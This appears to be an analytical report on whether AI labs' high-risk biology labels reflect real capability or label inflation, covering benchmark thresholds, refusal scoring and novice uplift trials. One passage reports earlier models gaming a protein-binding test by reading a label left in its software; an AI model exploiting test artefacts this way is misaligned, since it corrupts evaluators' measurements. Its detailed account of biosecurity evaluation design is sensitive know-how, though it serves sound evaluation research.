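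Part of the rise in the death rate among patients comes from doctors diagnosing fewer harmless tumours. The remaining patients are sicker on average, so their death rate goes up even if nobody's risk has changed. By Kim and colleagues' figures, diagnoses fell by about 45% from their peak. With the same number of deaths, that would multiply the death rate by about 1.8, but it rose by a factor of about 3.6. Shorter follow-up of recent patients may explain some of the gap, since people with very advanced cancer tend to die soon after diagnosis. But deaths within a year of diagnosis, which are less affected by the length of follow-up, also became more common.

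There is also evidence of a real increase outside Korea. The ASCO Post, a cancer news outlet, reported on a US study in which thyroid cancer diagnoses rose by 3% a year from 1974 to 2013. The death rate for advanced cases of papillary thyroid cancer, the most common type, also rose. Overdiagnosis probably explains most of Korea's fifteenfold rise, but some of that rise may have been real.

### High school and college grades

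Grade inflation is a rise in grades without a matching rise in learning. Sanchez (2022), a researcher at the testing company ACT, describes a study conducted with Moore of 4.3 million students at more than 4,700 American public high schools. After adjusting for differences between students and schools, they found that the average grade rose from 3.17 in 2010 to 3.36 in 2021, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Over the same period, average scores on ACT's college admissions test fell from about 21.0 to 20.3.

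This comparison has several weaknesses. The mix of students taking the test changed, and The Hechinger Report, an education news site, notes that some take it only because their high school requires it. Grades also reflect effort and participation, which the test doesn't measure. And ACT has an interest in the result, because it sells the test and recommends that colleges use it alongside grades.

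Missing data can even reverse the trend. A follow-up study, *High School Grade Inflation and Academically Discrepant College Readiness Indicators* (Sanchez, 2026), looked at students whose grades were much better than their test scores. Their share of all test takers seemed to fall from 9.9% to 4.3% in a decade because more students hadn't reported their grades. When Sanchez estimated the missing grades, the share had risen to about 28%. A count of AI labels could go wrong in the same way if developers with less alarming results were less likely to publish them.

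Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022), in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, came closer to an ideal test. They went question by question through the 2001 to 2012 final exams in two required science courses at a public liberal arts college. In each course, 9 of the 12 exams were identical to one from another year, so the researchers could compare students who earned the same score on the same exam in different years. Machines or teams of teachers marked the exams.

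The later students got better course grades for the same exam performance. The increase was 0.053 or 0.060 points a year, depending on how the researchers controlled for the exam. Over eleven years, that is about 0.6 points, or most of the way from a B to an A-minus.

The evidence is unusually direct, but it comes from only one college, and the exam counted for 20 to 26% of the course grade. Students could have improved at the coursework that made up the rest. Denning and colleagues think increased learning is an unlikely explanation, partly because earlier research found that American students were spending less time studying.

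Pattison, Grodsky and Muller, whose study Inside Higher Ed reported on, object to judging grade inflation by average grades. They think it matters more whether good grades still predict success after college. In their data on graduates from three periods between the 1970s and the 1990s, the link between grades and entering a prestigious profession held steady. Average grades at four-year colleges fell in the same data, from 2.73 in 1972 to 2.33 in 1992. Stuart Rojstaczer, a retired professor who has written extensively on grade inflation, said there must be a "huge error". The researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by them, and Pattison replied that averages depend heavily on which students are included.

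Grades can keep their predictive value while standards slip. If every student's grade rises by half a point, the strongest students still have the highest grades. But grades predict less well once most students reach the top grade, because excellent and mediocre students can then have identical grades, as *Graduate grade inflation at a U.S. research-intensive university* points out. AI risk labels would reach that point sooner because they have only two or three tiers.

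### Five tests for AI labels

These studies suggest five tests of whether high labels reflect inflation or real growth in capability.

| Test | What inflation predicts | What real growth predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the world | The harm that the label warns about stays flat as labels spread | Harm rises, or more serious attempts come close to succeeding | Safeguards prevent harm; attackers may not have tried yet |
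| A fixed yardstick for old and new models | New models get the label at scores that left older models without it | New models with the label score far above older models without it | New models may have seen the test in training; the test may be too easy |
| Independent assessors | Outsiders applying the same definition often choose a lower tier | Outsiders usually choose the same tier | Developers control access; outsiders may reuse the developer's tests |
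| Weaker models as a control | Models that are clearly weak would get the label too | Clearly weak models fall well short | A cheap new model may be stronger than an old flagship |
| The later fate of precautionary labels | Further testing confirms few labels, and developers withdraw or ignore the rest | Further testing confirms many labels | Developers choose which labels to revisit; a cautious rule produces many unconfirmed labels anyway |

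The fixed yardstick is the most direct way to check whether the labelling standard has changed. It gives old and new models the same test, just as the repeated science exams did with earlier and later students. The developer should also run its full current assessment on an old model that it once cleared. If the old model would now be labelled High, either the original tests missed an ability or the standard has loosened. Checking whether the old model can do what the threshold describes would help show which.

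Leaked questions are a more serious problem for AI than they were for Denning and colleagues. If students had got hold of old exams, their scores would have risen without extra learning, so the grades that went with a given score should have fallen. Those grades rose, so leaks can't explain the result. But a new AI model that has seen the answers looks more capable than it is, which makes its label look better deserved. A private test avoids much of this problem if its questions stay the same and the old models are still available to run.

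Independent assessors can disagree with a developer only if they get enough access. Park and colleagues selected 6,846 patients, but Korean hospitals refused to share the records of 960, about 14%. If hospitals with more doubtful diagnoses had been more likely to refuse, the sample would have been skewed. AI developers have more control than the hospitals did, since they decide who can test an unreleased model and for how long. Outsiders who reuse the developer's tests will also repeat any flaws in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right.

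The weaker models serve as controls, as lung cancer and stroke did in the Korean study. The best choice is a model that everyone agrees is far below the threshold. If even this model is rated dangerous in the developer's tests, something is wrong with the tests or the cutoff. An old model usually makes a better control than a cheap new one, because even a small model released in 2026 may really have crossed a threshold defined against a fixed 2021 baseline.

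Precautionary labels should be judged against how likely the developer thought the model was to have crossed the threshold. Two confirmed labels out of ten is about right if the developer gave each model a 20% chance, but far too few if it privately expected eight. The confirmation rate can stay steady while the standard for labelling loosens, so this test is better at finding wrong labels than at detecting a change in the standard.

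Researchers should count labels that nobody revisits separately from those that a developer withdraws. A newer model may replace the old one within months, leaving the developer little reason to pay for more tests. Confirming a label doesn't settle whether the threshold marks serious danger. Similarly, the Korean tumours were real cancers, but many would never have hurt anyone.

### Prevented harm looks like absent danger

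Outcomes are hard to use as a test for AI because models labelled high-risk also get safeguards, so a lack of reported harm may mean only that the safeguards worked.

The Korean researchers faced a version of this problem. About 93% of the patients in Kang and colleagues' data had surgery, so in principle surgery could have kept deaths flat even if the disease had become more common. But Park and colleagues note that treatment hadn't improved much, and the extra cures would have had to offset the extra disease almost exactly every year. Deaths also stayed level when diagnoses fell after 2012, although three years is a short time to see a change in deaths from a cancer that often grows slowly.

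For AI, some invented numbers show how little a quiet year can tell us. Suppose that serious incidents of some kind happen at a rate of 0.1 a year without any help from a model. A dangerous model without safeguards would add one a year, and safeguards would prevent 95% of those, leaving 0.05. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate r, the chance of a year with none is e^(−r):

- If the model is harmless, the rate is 0.1 and the chance of a quiet year is about 90%.
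- If the model is dangerous but has safeguards, the rate is 0.15 and the chance is about 86%.
- If the model is dangerous and has no safeguards, the rate is 1.1 and the chance is about 33%.

With safeguards in place, a year without incidents is almost as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. An incident-free record would have to last about 22 years to be three times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. Without safeguards, it would have to last just over one year.

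Researchers can partly get around this by studying cases where the safeguards don't apply. If a developer releases an equally capable model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can run it without the company's monitoring, so harm involving that model would be more informative. Developers can also study the requests their safeguards blocked and estimate how many would have led to real harm. That estimate would be rough, since many blocked users are probably curious, doing legitimate work or testing the safeguards.

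*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends incident reporting and repeated independent evaluation. It also warns that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories, classified networks or real crises. Better testing can therefore make up for only some of the missing evidence about outcomes.

Counting total harm, rather than harm per labelled model, is also important. Adding low-risk cases to a group lowers its average risk even if the number of serious cases stays the same, as happened with the death rate among Korean patients. Similarly, if developers began labelling many harmless models, incidents per labelled model would fall even if the dangerous models remained just as dangerous.

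### Results that both explanations predict

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose that a person is deciding whether real growth or inflation explains most of the rise in high labels. The odds they should give to growth after seeing a result are

odds before × (probability of the result if growth is right ÷ probability of the result if inflation is right).

A new model's high score on a saturated test, which nearly all current models do well on, barely helps distinguish capability growth from label inflation. If, to use invented probabilities, a high score is 98% likely under growth and 95% likely under inflation, it multiplies the odds of growth over inflation by only about 1.03. A harder test, given to old and new models alike, provides stronger evidence if only the new models succeed. If that result is 60% likely under growth and 10% likely under inflation,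 figures that are also invented, it multiplies the odds by six.

| Belief that growth explains most of the rise | Sceptic | Undecided | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| After a high score on the saturated test | 20.5% | 50.8% | 80.5% |
| After the new models alone pass the harder test | 60% | 86% | 96% |

The sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. The saturated test raises them to about 1.03 to 4, or only 20.5%, while the harder test raises them to 6 to 4, or 60%. The sceptic and the believer can reasonably keep disagreeing after seeing an impressive score on the saturated test.

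More results of the same kind don't help much. Ten high scores on ten saturated tests would move the undecided person only to about 58%, even if the tests were independent. Tests that cover similar material aren't independent, so they would move that person less. A low score would be more informative, lowering the figure to 29%, but low scores on these tests are rare.

Choosing the probabilities is the hard part in practice, because someone who already believes in inflation or growth can decide after any result that their explanation would have predicted it. Both sides should therefore write down what they expect before the result comes in. They can't do that for the rise in high labels itself. People proposed both explanations to account for a rise they had already seen, so the number of labels can't favour either one.

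## How do biology test scores turn into a high label?

In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI rely on written questions, planning exercises and computer tasks, then decide whether the scores are low enough to rule out the danger.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic decided to strengthen its protections for Claude Opus 4 before it knew how the model would score. Its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed ASL-3 protections but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then chose to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary, because it wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice.

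Anthropic's policy required the stricter protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. Mixed test results were therefore enough for the label.

In the most realistic test, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average of 25%. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated the uplift, the ratio of each group's score to the internet-only group's, as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. All the participants still made critical mistakes.

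Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and Opus 4 was 0.27 below that limit. The company considered this too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and the trial's small size supports that judgment. If the spreads of 13 points that Anthropic reports for both groups are standard deviations, and each group had nine people, the uplift figure has a standard error of about 0.5. A repeat with different people could therefore easily have put Opus 4 above the limit.

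Anthropic also set an upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, above which it expected significant additional risk. Ho and Berg (2025) found this confusing in their review for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, because five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached that threshold against this control group, so the trial could only have cleared Opus 4 or left it in doubt.

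The other tests were mixed:

- On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted towards ruling the threshold out and a score above 80% towards ruling it in. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did better than experts on 17. Anthropic's threshold was 27, and Sonnet 3.7 had managed 18, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.
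- On four sets of questions about laboratory biology, Opus 4 matched or beat people on three but was far below them at interpreting figures.
- Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. They also found errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

Opus 4's ASL-3 label did follow a measurable improvement. Under the same grading rules, the uplift was 1.53 times with Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 times with Opus 4. Anthropic also didn't give Sonnet 4 the label, so it wasn't applying ASL-3 to every new model.

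Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company wasn't certain that the model posed a severe risk, but it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist build a far more destructive weapon. The label was provisional from the start, since Anthropic said it would keep studying the model and "may remove or adjust" the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

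Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, even though they didn't think companies' tests gave strong evidence that chatbots could help amateurs make bioweapons. They argued that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. A developer that has to rule out the danger will therefore keep applying the label to high-scoring models until someone designs a better test.

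### OpenAI's four tests for the High tier

OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 when it decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology. According to a copy of its explanation on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it chose to be cautious.

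OpenAI's biology label for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was also precautionary. The company gave much the same kind of reason both times, which is some evidence that its standard hasn't loosened. The precautionary label also means that after another year of testing, it was still unclear whether these models meet the definition of High.

OpenAI's tests are based on the hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for novices is skill in the wet lab, where people handle biological materials. OpenAI is especially interested in troubleshooting and in tacit knowledge, which experienced people have but rarely write down. If a model can supply that knowledge as well as a good expert, it might help a novice get past the obstacle. Four tests measure whether a model can supply it in writing.

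The virology troubleshooting test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It has 322 questions, each describing a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. When 36 virology experts took the test, they averaged 22.1%, and an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31% and uses it as an estimate of the 80th percentile, the score that about one expert in five would beat.

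ProtocolQA has 108 questions about published lab procedures to which the question writers added a serious error. The model reads what went wrong in the experiment and explains in its own words how to fix the procedure. The original questions were multiple choice, which OpenAI considers easier and less realistic. The threshold is 54%, the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience.

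The tacit knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and never published. They cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. Some should be answerable only by people who know others in the field, and some only by people who have tried the procedure. The threshold is a consensus baseline of 80%, based on the most common expert response to each question, so it isn't directly comparable with the other three thresholds.

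TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that are not available online. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, altered any that came from publications, and wrote three questions about each, 156 in all. Each question describes a realistic mistake, such as breaking up a sample the wrong way, and the failed result. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and the threshold is again the 80th percentile of expert scores, here 36.4%.

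| Test | Raw score | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

OpenAI reports the raw scores, the scores with refusals counted as correct, and the thresholds. The middle column is calculated from these, assuming refusals account for the whole difference between the two scores. Astra crosses two thresholds on its raw scores and three after either adjustment.

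The thresholds are less exact than they look. The TroubleshootingBench threshold is the 80th percentile among 12 scientists, roughly the third-best score, so recruiting one or two different scientists could have moved it by several points. Astra's raw score was 12 points above the threshold, a comfortable but not enormous margin. The virology result is more secure because that threshold comes from more experts and Astra's raw score was nearly 25 points above it.

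Developers also choose different thresholds for the same test. On the virology questions, Anthropic used the experts' average of 22.1% in 2025, while OpenAI used 31%. A model scoring 25% would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference no longer matters for Astra, which scores far above both.

### What a refused question is worth

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions or to answer them only in part. Marking these responses wrong would understate the ability of a model that could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore counts them as correct, so the score is the highest the model could have reached if it had answered every question in full.

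The choice of how to count refusals matters most on the tacit knowledge test. Astra answered about 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63.33%). Counting refusals as correct raises the total to 54 (90%), so it refused or only partly answered about 16 and got 6 wrong. Of the 44 questions it answered, it got 38 right (about 86%), which is still above the 80% threshold.

To reach 80% on the full test, Astra would have needed 48 correct answers, including 10 of the 16 questions it refused. If it had done as well on those 16 as on the questions it answered, it would have got about 14 right. Random guessing among four choices would have added only 4 correct answers on average, for a total score of 70%. Getting half of the 16 right would have raised the score to about 77%, just below the threshold.

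Whether Astra would have crossed therefore depends on how hard the refused questions were. Models tend to refuse questions that sound dangerous, and those may or may not be harder than the rest. The calculation also assumes that the percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions and that OpenAI identified the refusals correctly. Astra probably would have crossed, but the raw score alone doesn't show it.

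Counting refusals as correct has an awkward side effect. If a model gets a share *a* of the questions it answers right, and refuses a share *r*, its adjusted score is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*.

If refusals count as correct, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly scores 70% when it refuses none, 80% when it refuses a third, and 100% when it refuses all of them. A developer could therefore push a model over the threshold by training it to refuse more, without teaching it any biology. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training.

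Leaving refusals out avoids this problem, because the 70% model scores 70% however much it refuses, as long as the questions it refuses are no harder or easier than the rest. SecureBio uses this method in its own tests. But if a model refuses 90% of a test, its score is based on only the remaining tenth and is hard to compare with other scores. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had some of the highest adjusted scores on two of SecureBio's biology tests while refusing between 35% and 90% of the questions.

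Counting refusals as correct makes sense when a developer is deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because any error overstates the model's knowledge and so errs on the side of caution. Leaving refusals out is better when judging whether models have improved over time, because otherwise a rise in refusals would look like a rise in knowledge.

A more direct solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse. OpenAI had such a version of Astra and reported its results on harder biology tests. Giving that version the 60 tacit knowledge questions would largely settle whether Astra knew the answers to the 16 it refused.

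### Tests that every new model passes

OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, and it is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra would have crossed one threshold, in virology, and missed one, on ProtocolQA. OpenAI also relied on outside testing, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and earlier laboratory studies, so dropping the two tests wouldn't necessarily change the label, but it would leave less written evidence than "three out of four" suggests.

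A test may be called saturated because models outscore experts or because they are close to a perfect score. Anthropic called the virology test saturated in May 2025 because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average. A month later, Ho and Berg described it as the only one of the three most common biology benchmarks that wasn't largely saturated, since models were still well short of a perfect score. A test that can no longer show that any leading model is below expert level can still show which model is best.

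The comparison with experts matters more for the label. Once every new model scores above the threshold, a developer can no longer use the test to rule out high risk. If this happens with all the tests, the High label becomes the default.

The label may still be correct. All of these models belong in the High tier if expert-level troubleshooting is enough to help a novice. Otherwise, the tests will keep producing the same false positive. More results from these tests can't settle the question, but wet-lab studies could, and OpenAI says such studies may still change its conclusion about Astra.

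The scores are also biased downward, because they are only a lower bound on what Astra can do. On ProtocolQA, even with refusals counted as correct, Astra got about 49 of 108 questions right and needed 59. Someone who worked hard to get the best out of the model might close that gap. Counting refusals as correct may overstate Astra's ability while the testing conditions understate it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

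### The four tests for Critical

By contrast, Astra didn't cross the threshold on any of OpenAI's four tests for the Critical tier in biology, which assess whether a model could help an expert design something new. In each test, the model works with harmless stand-ins and makes predictions that scientists can compare with laboratory data.

| Test | What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
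|---|---|---|---|
| Viral shell packaging | Which altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its activity | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Which of 35 mammals' receptor proteins let three bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Virus and host evolution | Which mutations will appear next in a virus that infects bacteria, and in its host's DNA | 12.58 | 9.40 (lower is better) |

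In the packaging test, a score of 1 means the model ranked 1,100 unseen variants perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the real one. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288. Astra scored much higher, but did no better than OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. The two models also scored about the same on cell entry, with Sol at 0.43. The only clear gain was on SHP2, from 0.30 to 0.40.

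These results count against the idea that OpenAI raises every label. It found the same model Critical in cybersecurity but well short of Critical on most of these biology tests. Refusals can't explain the low scores, because OpenAI also tested the helpful-only version.

But the thresholds have a much weaker basis than those for High. They aren't scores that human experts achieved. OpenAI set three of them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, calls them preliminary, and says choosing them was difficult. It introduced the tests for those three thresholds in the same document that reported Astra's scores on them. If OpenAI had set the SHP2 threshold at 0.40 instead of 0.60, Astra would have reached it, and outsiders can't easily tell which figure is right.

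The tests also don't cover the half of the Critical definition about making a threat without human intervention. All four measure biological prediction on a computer, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could run a laboratory.

Two older tests show how a poor proxy can make a model look weak. In one, Astra had to find the only protein out of five that would bind to a target, without knowing that there was only one. It scored 0%, although a random pick should be right a fifth of the time. OpenAI retired the test after noticing that earlier versions of the model had worked out how many proteins would bind from a label left in the test's software. It retired the other test, on DNA design, because the answer key consisted of another program's predictions, so a model could improve its score by copying that program's mistakes.

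On November 24, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's GPT-6 models had bound to five targets. The result shows that a score of zero on a protein-binding test was a poor measure of what the models could do with proteins. It doesn't show that the models are Critical, because making a protein that binds isn't the same as designing a pathogen.

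### What changed with GPT-6.2

OpenAI's biology tests were already changing before GPT-6.2 came out. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2026), published in October for a life sciences model, still included TroubleshootingBench and all four Critical tests, but the tacit knowledge test no longer appeared under that name.

Better scores don't seem to explain why OpenAI worded the High label more firmly for the GPT-6.2 models. Scores fell slightly on the High tests, and Mowshowitz found only a small overall improvement on the Critical ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability.

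OpenAI did add new kinds of test, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). One measures whether the model can predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and another whether it can invent new methods in computational biology. A third puts the model in charge of a simulated laboratory for a project that would take several weeks, where it must operate instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes. This laboratory test comes closer to measuring the part of the Critical definition that the older tests missed. But OpenAI has no threshold for it yet, and lists its "additional informational assessments" separately from the tests it uses to decide between tiers.

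OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would produce ideas for new biological threats. According to the verdict Turner quotes, the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts creatively. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge. The result is reassuring about such users, but the Critical threshold concerns help for experts, who would know much better what to ask.

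### From expert answers to a capable novice

Both companies' definitions concern what a person with basic training could do with a model's help, but most of the tests measure what the model knows. To use that knowledge, the person has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

The written tests skip most of these steps. An expert wrote each question and included the details that matter, which a beginner might not notice. Multiple-choice questions also list the correct answer among the options. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial changes to public procedures, and a real attacker could look up the correct procedure, as Ho and Berg point out about the original version.

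Ho and Berg also discuss two obstacles that the tests hardly cover: physical skill, which people learn by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up secretly. They think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of physical skill, since expert virologists don't seem to regard it as much more important than other obstacles. Many people already have access to suitable laboratory equipment.

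Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) accepts that there is a gap between answering questions, improving a written plan and helping someone in a laboratory. But it argues that a model, unlike a website, can sort reliable information from misleading information and respond when a step fails. It also notes that a 2023 experiment found no significant difference between people using a language model and people using only the internet. Anthropic's own planning trial, which had a similar design, found a large difference in 2025. This suggests that models had become more useful to people, not just better at tests, although the two trials used different participants and graders.

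A rough calculation shows how a model can outscore experts and still usually fail to get a novice through a project. Suppose the project runs into five problems like those in TroubleshootingBench, and the first answer to each has to be right. If the model is right 57% of the time, as Astra was on the questions it answered, the novice has about a 6% chance of getting five correct answers in a row. With help from an expert at the 36.4% threshold, the chance is about 0.6%.

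In a real laboratory, people can try again after a failure, and a model that can keep answering questions could be especially useful on the second and third attempts. Working virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, yet they run successful experiments, presumably because they can look at the sample, change something and see what happens. A written test doesn't measure this trial and error, for the expert or the model. A better test would give novices a real laboratory task, with and without the model, and count how many finish it.

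## Do labelled models help people do dangerous biology?

Researchers have run only a few studies that give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do the same biology tasks. Such studies are slow and expensive, and most tested models from 2025.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest study so far of novices working in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together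 stood in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and scientists use it in gene therapy. Participants got safety training, equipment and materials, but no laboratory instructions.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These included Claude Opus 4, which had received its ASL-3 label a month earlier, and GPT-5 once it came out in August. The trial therefore tested models that already had high-risk labels. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain much of the result.

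The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other results suggested a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after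 seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announces a large laboratory study that it was funding with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. This is almost certainly the Active Site trial, since the design matches and Hong and colleagues name both organisations as funders. The Forum's members include the companies whose models were tested. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication, but neither had authority over the design.

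### What the null result can exclude

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone and that a model doubles this to 10%. In groups the size of Active Site's, that means about four successes against eight, a gap that chance can easily create or erase. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power). For 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 430 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. Active Site had fewer than a fifth as many.

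The trial's researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Groups of 75 people would have been large enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were harder than expected, and the researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

This result should only slightly change the view of someone who took the possibility of a doubling seriously. A trial like this would miss a true doubling of the odds 64% of the time, and would detect no effect about 95% of the time if the models had none. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling, the estimate would fall from 50% to about 22%. The AI group did slightly worse, which should lower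 both estimates a bit further. A developer that labels any model that has more than a small chance of having crossed the threshold could accept everything in the paper and still keep the label.

The trial is more informative about absolute success rates. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which suggests a true rate between about 2% and 13%. Under these conditions, then, mid-2025 models couldn't get even a fifth of novices through this work in eight weeks. Active Site writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right.

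Active Site made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials and letting people do the tasks separately. But it also made the work harder by barring them from studying outside the sessions and giving them only four hours of training in using AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work to a model. A determined person might get much more out of the same models.

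### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that nearly everyone overestimated how well the novices would do. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest.

| Median forecast of people completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
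|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they may not have been wrong about how much AI helps in relative terms. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success a bit more than twice as likely, which is within the trial's 95% range for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). The virologists, who were furthest off on the success rates, predicted a smaller relative gain than the superforecasters did.

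Forecasters changed their risk estimates only slightly after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A major outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a repeat of the study in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

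They don't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group is 7% if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those figures may be too low because, according to Parry and colleagues, models' scores on written benchmarks have outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 already beat 94% of experts on the virology troubleshooting test described earlier in early 2025. The AI group in the laboratory trial had access to o3 from the first day.

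### Novices at a computer

The same generation of models helped novices far more when the work was entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people difficult biology problems from eight sets, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI.

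Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, reports that novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Novices using AI still got most of the problems wrong. The ratio of these rounded averages is about 3.4, so the larger headline figure presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.

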